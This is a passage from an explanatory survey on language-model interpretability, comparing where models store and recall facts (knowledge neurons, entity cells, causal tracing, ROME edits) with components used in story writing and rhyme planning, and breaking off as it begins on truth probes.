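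With a worked example in the prompt, the circuit included new heads that attended to the example. On a test of forming comparative adjectives, removing these heads lowered the score from 62 to 33, while removing random heads lowered it only to 58. Here too, a model uses some different heads when the prompt supplies something useful, even though the answer must still come from what it learned in training.

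### Newer work

The measurements above come from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, most of them from the GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia families. Current models are far larger and differ in design, but the basic account is still used. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents, as an idealised case, a model in which attention heads route information between tokens and MLP layers perform the recall.

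Later research has refined the account of the middle of the pathway, where the relation reaches the last token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers isolated the relation from the subject at the last token and transplanted it into other prompts. The paper itself finds that how concentrated the information about a relation is in individual heads depends on how specific the relation is, which it approximates by the range of answers the relation allows. That fits the uneven ablation results in Pythia, where some relations depended much more than others on a few kinds of head.

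A mathematical result helps explain why studies disagree about the roles of attention and MLP layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs idealised networks that select the right fact about a subject in different ways. In one, attention only averages the tokens and an MLP selects the fact. Another has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation instead. Both work, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which component selects the fact. Training could plausibly produce either mechanism or a mixture, so a result from one model family may not hold in another.

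Some papers also challenge the idea that a model recalls facts through a single compact route. *Summing Up The Facts* found four mechanisms contributing in parallel, and *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. If that claim is right, the hydra effect could make many experiments that remove recall components less informative.

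Findings about individual heads are also harder to apply to many newer models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) notes that the original causal tracing located facts in models where every attention head has its own key and value weights. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share these weights. Yu and colleagues scaled the value vectors of their memory head, but scaling the shared value vectors in a grouped-query model would change every head in the group.

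## Are facts stored in particular neurons or layers?

Research on the recall pathway describes broad stages, such as early MLP layers gathering information at the end of a subject's name. Some researchers have looked more narrowly for a handful of neurons that hold one fact, or for the one layer that stores it. If such places exist, a developer could correct or delete a fact there without changing anything else, including the model's ability to tell stories. Suppressing certain neurons does make a model worse at recalling a particular fact or person, but the evidence that those neurons store the information is much weaker.

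### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for such neurons in BERT, which fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 neurons in each. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every neuron at the blank by how much it contributed to the probability of "Dublin". They used a technique called integrated gradients, which raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and adds up the effect on the answer along the way:

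$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $P(\alpha \bar w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is $\alpha \bar w$. If only this neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, which is the probability lost by setting the neuron's activation to zero.

A neuron could score highly on one prompt because it responds to the wording or the grammar. The researchers therefore used about nine phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the top score, then discarded any that didn't recur across most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The researchers adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the small number isn't a discovery about BERT.

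Pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Some of these neurons therefore seem to correspond to a relation, such as "capital of", more than to any single fact.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead chose neurons for being highly active, the same interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the fact's neurons were chosen for their large effect on the answer. About 71% of the probability also remained after those neurons were set to zero, so BERT must have had other ways of producing "Dublin".

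Dai and colleagues also edited the neurons' output weights. To change a fact, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from these weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To delete a whole relation, they set the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 107% on that relation and by 1% on others. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. These effects are fairly selective, but the researchers measured side effects only on other facts, not on ordinary prose or stories.

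Researchers have also found knowledge neurons in newer models. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues asked questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. They located the neurons for each fact using direct questions, then zeroed both sets on combined questions that the model had answered correctly. In LLaMA3-8B, 92% of the answers became wrong, compared with 4% after zeroing random neurons. In LLaMA2-7B the figures were 64% and 26%, so general disruption accounts for much more of the damage in that model. The experiment compares recall with reasoning, and it shows that the two are hard to separate when the reasoning needs the facts.

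Many interpretability researchers now doubt that the neuron is the right unit of analysis. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a later version of this attribution method as its baseline and argues for using features instead of neurons.

### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to one person, place or thing across many relations, rather than to one fact. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

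For each of 200 well-known entities, they wrote prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to $z$, the number of standard deviations from that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, and ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

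A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to Trump whatever the prompt asks about him. Yona and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of entities. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's topmost layers. The results are compatible because Dai and colleagues examined the position where the model outputs the answer, while Yona and colleagues examined the subject's name, where recall begins.

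Some neuron will always rank first, even if it has little effect on recall, so the researchers tested the top-ranked neuron by multiplying its activation by factors down to −3. For the Obama neuron, this cut a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a check of this kind.

The method found no neuron that passed for the other 69 entities, which include Berlin, Chicago, Mexico, George Washington, Mark Twain, Muhammad Ali and *The Matrix*. Obscurity can't explain these failures, and it's hard to see a pattern, since the method did find passing neurons for London, Boston, Abraham Lincoln and *Toy Story*. It also found them for Thor and Scooby-Doo, so these neurons aren't limited to real people and places.

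Some of the neurons may respond to a name more than to an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid had the same top neuron, as did Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at that word. But spelling can't fully explain the matches, because "FBI" and its full form also led to one neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts and most misspellings of "Barack Obama".

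The researchers then tried to make the model recall facts without seeing the name. They replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set X's vector to the average for an entity, and activated the Obama neuron there. They tested this method on 109 questions that the model got right when the name was present, counting the model as right if the correct answer's first token was among its top five predictions. Activating the matching neuron produced the right answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for another entity's neuron.

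That is a striking result for a single neuron, but the pushes could be very large. The researchers tried strengths of up to 200 times the natural difference between the entity and the average, and reported the best one for each entity. Like the outsized steering that Che and Li examined, such pushes are weak evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the neuron. The same doubt applies to the suppression test, which used negative factors.

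Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Models from other families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Neurons that passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

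In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also hurt recall of the control entity. The evidence for entity cells is therefore strong in one model, Qwen, but they are doubtful as a general account of factual recall. Even in Qwen, Yona and colleagues describe them as access points to facts that are spread more widely through the network.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up a fact. They chose a narrow task, recalling whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. A first name or surname alone usually doesn't identify the sport, so the model has to combine the tokens of the name before it can look up the sport.

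The team divided the process into three stages. The first two layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token. The next five MLP layers convert the result into a representation of the athlete, from which a simple weighted sum can extract the sport. Later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a weighted sum derived from that head's weights lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. When the team also removed the second stage's attention heads and all the text before the name, the five MLP layers still gave 85% accuracy, and including more layers raised this to 94%.

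Removing the earlier text had only a small effect. The model looked up the athlete's sport when it read the name, even when nothing in the prompt had mentioned sport. It presumably does the same when the athlete appears in a short story. If so, this part of recall also runs during creative writing, which matters for any attempt to separate recall from invention.

The team had now isolated a small network that demonstrably stored the facts, but they mostly failed to work out how its neurons did it. Although they ruled out some simple hypotheses, they found no understandable explanation of what the individual neurons contributed.

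Superposition is one likely reason. If each neuron helps look up many athletes, and each athlete depends on many neurons, no neuron's role can be described on its own. The task may be another reason. Adding numbers produces intermediate results, such as carried digits, that researchers can search for, but looking up athletes' sports produces hardly any, because knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help with the next. The team's best guess was that these layers contain little further structure to find, and that researchers would do better to study the representation they output.

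This doesn't contradict the Qwen results, because one neuron could be enough to start the retrieval of facts about Obama even if the facts are spread over many weights. In that case, finding the neuron still leaves most of the storage unexplained.

Another approach is to construct MLPs that store chosen facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, which describes the mechanism in trained models as still unclear. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula that sets the weights without training. These constructions prove that an MLP can store facts efficiently, but a trained model might store them differently.

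### Editing a fact somewhere else

For whole layers, the best-known evidence of storage came from editing. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose a layer and then changed facts there with a method called ROME, which adds a simple matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer:

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}$$

The vector $b$ limits the change largely to one subject, and $a$ pushes the output towards the new answer. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in the layers that tracing had identified.

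The researchers behind *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. In one of their examples, the edit teaches the model that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P'[\text{new}] - P[\text{new}]}{1 - P[\text{new}]}$$

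$P[\text{new}]$ and $P'[\text{new}]$ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. For each fact and layer, they also used causal tracing to calculate how much of the original answer's lost probability could be restored from that layer. If edits work best at the layer where the fact is stored, edit success and the amount restored should rise together.

Edits did not work better where tracing had shown a stronger effect. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

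ROME rarely fails, which leaves tracing little to predict. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing also helped little in tests of other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing the right answer or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty of room for tracing to improve the prediction, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

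These results show that changing a fact by editing a layer does not prove that the fact is stored there. A likely explanation is that the residual stream is a sum, so an edit in any of many layers can add enough to outweigh what the model retrieves elsewhere. Causal tracing is still valid as a measure of where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, but edits can succeed at other points. Tracing also helped with choosing which token to edit, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

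The objection also applies to knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues' comparison with random neurons shows that not just any four neurons will work, but it doesn't show whether well-chosen neurons elsewhere would have worked equally well. This is fairly good news for a developer who only wants to change what a model says, because control doesn't require first finding where facts are stored.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses

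All these searches start from prompts that a model completes correctly. Some correct completions are guesses based on how a name sounds, as with Federico López's birthplace, or answers that the prompt's wording favours whatever the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* examines a widely used set of 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. It classifies 510 of the answers as probably relying on such shortcuts, and 365 as concerning subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

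They then built a separate set of prompts for each of four situations. The exact recall prompts were about well-known subjects, the model's answers were correct and stable across rewordings, and the filters found no clue in the wording. The heuristics prompts were about invented people, so the model could have no memories of them. The guesswork prompts produced answers of the right type, such as a city, that changed with rewording. The generic text prompts were Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word.

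Causal tracing gave different results for each set. Exact recall in GPT-2 XL produced the familiar peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Generic text produced no such peak. Both generic text and guesses depended on late layers at the end of the prompt. Answers based on heuristics had no decisive location. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text.

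The researchers also mixed the three kinds of factual prompt in equal parts, and the familiar peak reappeared in the average. Yet the model answered two-thirds of those prompts by heuristic or guesswork, and such prompts show no peak on their own. Averaging over unsorted prompts can therefore produce a "site of recall" that the model doesn't use for most of them.

Of the experiments in this line of research, this one comes closest to comparing factual recall with ordinary writing. It found a large difference, which supports the idea that the middle MLP layers play a special role when a model retrieves a fact. But the comparison doesn't cover creative generation. The experiment tested next-word prediction in encyclopedia sentences, only where the next word was unlikely to be a name or number, and the researchers used a story about unicorns only to illustrate generic text. The model's confidence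 may also explain part of the difference, because the results changed when the researchers analyzed high-probability and low-probability answers separately.

A small classifier could use the tracing results to distinguish the four situations with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. This shows that the situations differ consistently inside the model, but causal tracing requires too many model runs per prompt to be a practical indicator for users.

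### Recall components during training

A map of recall components could also go out of date as a model learns. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 snapshots from the earlier part of OLMo-7B's training with the finished model, using 160 facts such as capitals, company headquarters and film directors. For each token, they traced back from the output to find which attention heads and MLP layers had contributed more than a threshold. They then labelled each component by whether it contributed to text in general, to subjects and answers, to the answers for one relation, or only to the answer for a particular fact.

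During training, the number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most were general at first, and specialised heads appeared later. General heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next. Heads that contributed only to particular answers had a 48% chance, and they often became inactive.

Turnover was even greater over longer stretches of training. Of the heads that had this answer-specific role in either the last snapshot (at 838 billion tokens) or the finished model (at 2.7 trillion), only about a fifth had it in both. A developer who identified such heads halfway through training would probably have to find them again at the end.

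The MLP layers looked much steadier. Most were general throughout, and the few that specialised usually became general again. This fits the view that MLP layers hold knowledge while attention heads change how the model uses it, but Hakimi and colleagues point out that their method favours such a result. They treated each MLP layer, which contains thousands of neurons, as one unit. A unit that large will contribute to almost everything, and its individual neurons could have changed roles many times without showing up in the measurements. They also used a stricter threshold for MLP layers than for heads.

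## Which components are at work when a model writes a story or a poem?

Researchers have studied creative writing inside language models much less than factual recall. The main evidence on stories comes from Liu and colleagues' search for components that track narrativity. Research on verse is narrower and tests whether a model picks its rhyme before it writes the line. Neither the work on stories nor the work on verse measures originality. Other researchers come closer to doing so when they look for weights that affect divergent thinking, or for steering vectors that make a model's output more creative.

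### Components that track narrativity

Liu and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads, neurons and SAE features that are more active the more story-like a text is. They used 13,530 passages of about a hundred words each, drawn from 11 narrative genres, such as fairy tales and memoirs, and 7 non-narrative genres, such as legal contracts and scientific abstracts. Three language models rated each passage for agency, event sequencing and world building, and the passage's narrativity score $n$ is the average of these ratings.

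The researchers then calculated how much each component contributed to each passage. For a neuron or a feature, the contribution $c$ is its average activation over the passage's tokens. For an attention head, it is the average length of the vector that the head outputs. They kept a component if

$$\text{corr}(c, n) \geq 0.5,$$

where corr is Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. In Llama, 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features passed, which is 2.7%, 0.9% and 0.1% of the totals.

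To find out whether the models depend on these components, the researchers ablated each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. For this they used 394 other passages, which people had rated and which had played no part in the search. They zeroed the heads and neurons, and they removed the features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream:

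$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} a_j f_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected features, and $a_j$ and $f_j$ are the activation and direction of feature $j$. If a set matters especially for stories, the damage should grow with narrativity. The table gives the correlation between damage and narrativity.

| Ablated set | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
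| Neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SAE features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

For random sets of the same size, the correlation was always between −0.06 and 0.07.

This result follows partly from how the researchers chose the components. Removing a feature has no effect on text where it is inactive, so removing features that are active on stories but not on contracts is bound to change stories more. The correlation also doesn't measure how large the damage was. Changes in what the models write are better evidence.

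Attention heads may matter more in storytelling than the weak result suggests, because the method measures only how strong a head's output is. It would miss a head that moves information about characters in stories and about clauses in contracts with equal strength. The result is therefore not enough to show that storytelling uses heads less than factual recall, in which they play a large part. Liu and colleagues also warn that their method may favour some types of component over others.

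### What the models write without them

The researchers next asked the models to write both a story and an explanation about each of 90 topics, such as a teacher, justice and repairing a bicycle. They worded each request five ways, which made 900 prompts. They left out GPT-2 Small because it often failed to write coherently. Two language models that had not rated the original passages judged the results.

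Before ablation, Llama's stories averaged 4.05 out of 5 for agency and its explanations 1.78. Ablating the selected features lowered agency by 1.53 points in Llama and 1.86 in Gemma, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.36. Event sequencing and world building also fell by more than a point in both models. These drops are averaged over all 900 prompts, half of which were for explanations. Explanations scored low on narrativity to begin with, so the effect on stories alone was probably larger.

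Ablating the selected neurons had a smaller effect, lowering agency by 0.43 points in Llama and 0.67 in Gemma, but this was still much more than ablating random neurons did. Ablating the selected heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads.

One of the prompts was "Write a story concerning repairing a bicycle." The intact Llama model wrote about a narrator who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. When the researchers removed only the features most closely associated with agency, Llama wrote that repairing a bicycle requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. The agency score fell from 5 to 1. The text was still fluent and about bicycles, so in this case the ablation changed the form of the writing without impairing the model's general command of language.

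Other outputs were worse. A request for a story about a river produced "River is a place where people gather. River is a place where people meet", followed by similar sentences. Ablating the features made 12.7% of Gemma's outputs and 14.1% of Llama's either nearly empty or very repetitive. Ablating random features did this to about 7% of outputs in both models. Excluding these outputs changed the effects on narrativity by at most 0.11 points, so they don't explain the drop.

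The random comparison is weak, however, because Liu and colleagues did not match the random features for how often they fire. That would explain why removing the random features from Llama changed almost nothing. A stronger comparison would use equally active features that have nothing to do with narrative. The search also found components that are less active on more story-like texts. These would make a natural comparison, but the researchers left them for later.

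### Agency, events and world building

If a model represented the three ingredients of narrativity separately, a developer might be able to adjust one at a time. To test this, Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to the ingredient its activity correlated with most strongly, then ablated each group on its own. In Llama, each group contained between 381 and 416 features. The table shows how each ablation changed the scores when the prompt asked for a story.

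| Group ablated in Llama | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency features | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event features | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World features | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features lowered the score for event sequencing more than removing the event features did. Removing the world features had little effect on anything, and affected world building no more than the rest. The results in Gemma were similar, so the groups don't work as three independent controls.

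This may be due to the nature of stories as much as to the models. Events in a story need a character to happen to, but a character seems to depend less on events. When the researchers removed Llama's event features, the bicycle story still had a character, a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to go to the park, but he never does anything about it.

Another problem is that only some of the features' automatic descriptions fit the theory well. An agency feature in Llama was described as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences", but other descriptions concern punctuation. A Gemma feature described as "punctuation and sentence endings" had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, presumably because stories have shorter sentences than contracts and scientific abstracts, and therefore more full stops. Such a feature is good at distinguishing stories from contracts,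 but it is hard to see it as part of what makes a story work.

Punctuation features are probably a minority, since the ten most common words in the feature descriptions include "action", "emotional" and "character" but not "punctuation". The researchers ablated them along with the rest, though, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage came from each kind.

### Story endings, science questions and hallucination

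Liu and colleagues also tested the ablated models on existing benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy after feature ablation, in percentage points, minus the change after random ablation.

| Benchmark | Task | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (English) | Pick the sensible ending to a short story | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| CosmosQA | Infer unstated causes and effects from personal blogs | −2.8 | −1.6 |
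| OpenBookQA | Answer science questions, given a relevant fact | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer a true answer to common misconceptions | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| FaithDial | Prefer a reply that is faithful to a supplied text | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| BEGIN | Prefer replies that a supplied text supports | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Performance fell most on choosing story endings, where the intact models scored 82.7% and 85.0% and guessing would give 50%. The researchers had found the features using English passages, but Gemma also lost 5.0 to 7.6 points in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. Llama showed no significant loss in those languages.

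Ablating the narrative features did not reduce accuracy on OpenBookQA more than ablating random features did. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 0.5 points when the narrative features were ablated and by 3.1 when random features were. The figure of +2.6 is the difference between these two drops, not an improvement in the model's science accuracy.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap between stories and science. On XStoryCloze, the model chooses the ending it gives the higher probability per token, so any damage to its prediction of story text directly affects its score. On OpenBookQA and CosmosQA, it only has to pick a letter. CosmosQA is also about stories, and the model's score on it fell much less than on XStoryCloze. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because the last three benchmarks in the table also compare the probabilities of whole texts, and none of those scores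 changed by as much as three points.

Those three benchmarks concern hallucination. Sui and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is a kind of storytelling, in which a model fills gaps in its knowledge with a plausible narrative. If so, a model without its narrative features should be less inclined to favour falsehoods. The TruthfulQA results fit this prediction, but Gemma's FaithDial score changed in the opposite direction, and the BEGIN scores hardly changed. Even the TruthfulQA result is hard to interpret, because the intact models scored only 25.0% and 28.9%, close to the 22.6% expected from guessing. All three benchmarks also use ready-made answers, so they can't show whether an ablated model would invent less when writing freely.

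The significance tests add to the doubt because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. The full results include 54 comparisons with random ablation, counting heads, neurons and the other languages, so at the usual 5% level we would expect two or three significant results by chance. Gemma's gain of 2.8 points on TruthfulQA, with a margin of 2.2, could be one of them, but the loss of 9.1 points on English story endings, with a margin of 2.3, is almost certainly not due to chance.

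### Half of a double dissociation

These results look like half of a double dissociation, since ablating one set of components impaired performance on story tasks but not on science questions. But the science questions came from OpenBookQA, which supplies the facts and so doesn't test recall. An easy way to test recall would be to ask the ablated models simple factual questions, such as which country the Colosseum is in.

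The other half would require the reverse experiment, in which a researcher ablates components that matter for recall, such as the middle MLP layers at the end of a subject's name, and then asks for a story about a bicycle. Liu and colleagues did not do this, so the results could simply mean that story tasks are more fragile.

One comparison counts against that explanation. In Gemma, ablating random features lowered scores more than ablating the narrative features did on science questions (3.1 points against 0.5), but much less on English story endings (2.6 against 11.6). The total amount of damage can't explain this reversal. The evidence is limited, though, because the difference on the 500 science questions only just exceeds its margin of error, and the reversal doesn't appear in Llama.

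Even a complete double dissociation would concern storytelling and not invention, since the study's narrative genres include biographies and histories.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhymed verse is useful for studying how a model composes, because the last word of a line has to satisfy a constraint already set when the line begins. The model could write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

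Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to stand in for the model's MLP layers. It has 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than the neurons they replace. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature promoted the others and the final output. The graph describes the stand-in, so they checked its predictions by changing features in Claude itself.

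Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise instead. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" through features that are active before comparisons, and then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

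When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

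The attribution graph supports the steering result because it came from a run without steering and correctly predicted where an intervention would work. Steering alone would be weak evidence that Claude normally works this way, especially since the suppression pushed the "rabbit" features negative instead of just switching them off. The larger doubt is whether the example is typical. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tool missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. They also estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

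The paper applies the same method to a factual prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

In both cases, the model uses the prompt to retrieve something it has learned, and later computation turns it into a word. Claude can't plan to end a line on "rabbit" unless it has learned what "rabbit" sounds like. So even this creative writing seems to rely on retrieval, although the sound of a word isn't a fact about the world in the usual sense. Lindsey and colleagues analysed the two prompts separately, so their results don't show how many components the tasks share.

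### Do smaller models plan?

Choosing a rhyme early and writing towards it are different abilities. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". Some models pass this test because they have features for "accountant" that lead them to write "an", and ablating those features changes the output.

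Couplets are harder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line, and in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters this changed the rhyme of the second. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. When the researchers kept those words and switched the steering off, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Unlike Claude, which set up the comparison with a rabbit, these models seem to have settled on a rhyme early without writing towards it.

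Predicting a coming rhyme with a probe also doesn't show that the model has planned it, because the first line already determines the rhyme sound. If that line ends in "fright", a probe can predict a word like "night" just by detecting "fright". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where a probe can predict the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activations makes the model write a different one.

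*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied the stricter test to small open models and found that they selected the rhyme when they reached it. Changing features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 generated lines. The intervention could almost completely determine the next token, but its influence faded before the end of the line.

The paper suggests that planning may appear somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, or that small models plan in a form the paper's tools can't detect. Either way, a map of creative components in a small model may miss something important in a large one. Half of the evidence on generated stories comes from Gemma-2-2B, which is in the size range where the line break had no effect.

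### Features in a model trained to write books

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) examines a model trained specifically for fiction. The researchers work for Pageshift Entertainment, which built the model by training a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 6,000 public-domain books. The model first writes a plan, with a premise, characters, rules of the fictional world and chapter outlines, and then writes the chapters. Much of its planning can therefore be read in the text.

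The researchers measured what the model attended to as it wrote. Typically, about half of its attention went to earlier material, such as the plan, and the rest to the current chapter. In one first chapter, the early and late layers attended more to the plan and the middle layers more to the chapter. Attention to the rules of the fictional world rose when the text turned to rival factions and their alliances.

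The researchers take this as confirmation that the model uses its plan, but the measurements are only correlational. Geva and colleagues blocked attention to a subject to see whether recall failed, but this study reports no similar test with the plan. The chapters also followed their plans imperfectly, with first chapters scoring 73% on the researchers' scale and the last chapter they evaluated scoring 51%.

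The researchers also trained an SAE with 82,944 features to look for recurring "writing mechanisms", an analysis they call exploratory. A language model read 3,600 generated samples and proposed labels for what it found. Merging duplicates left 1,632 labels. The researchers then looked for features that were active where a label applied, and renamed each feature according to the passages that activated it.

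To test a feature, they chose a point in the text and two possible next words, one that fitted the supposed mechanism ($t^+$) and one that did not ($t^-$), such as "conflict" and "peace". They measured the model's preference between the two as a difference in logits, and the support score is how far that preference falls when the feature is ablated:

$$J = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-), \qquad s = J_{\text{intact}} - J_{\text{ablated}}$$

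The researchers kept six mechanisms, one of which is a group of related features.

| Mechanism | Tests | Mean support score | Tests with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
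| General explanatory prose about a plot | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

Only the first two have much support. The last two are close to zero, and the feature for secret or uncanny discoveries had the expected effect in fewer than half of its tests. The feature made "secret" more likely relative to "ordinary", but made "conspiracy" less likely relative to "romance".

Even the stronger results are only modest evidence about storytelling. A feature that makes "conflict" more likely than "peace" at one point in a text might be raising the stakes of the plot, or it might just be favouring words about conflict. The researchers checked the surrounding passages to rule out the second explanation, but they discarded candidates that failed their tests, so the remaining scores look better than they would in a fresh sample. They also don't mention comparing these features with random ones, and they didn't test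 whether the same features matter for factual recall.

Even after training on thousands of novels, the model sometimes recalled real historical figures when asked for historical fiction and included them where the story didn't need them. Zierstek and colleagues, who report this as an informal observation, suspect that it is left over from instruction-style text in the original model's training.

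## Does a model keep fact and fiction apart internally?

A model that writes a story about a civilisation inside the sun should still answer correctly when the user asks whether anything could live there. To do this, it needs some way to keep what is true in the story separate from what is true in the world. It might have a separate state for fiction, with its own components, or it might draw on the same knowledge in both cases and change only how it uses that knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from truth probes, and most of it compares ordinary question answering with role-play, not story writing.

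### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe is a probe trained to separate true statements, such as "Krasnodar is in Russia", from false ones, such as "Krasnodar is in South Africa". Its weights define a direction in activation space, and a new statement's truth score is its position along that direction.

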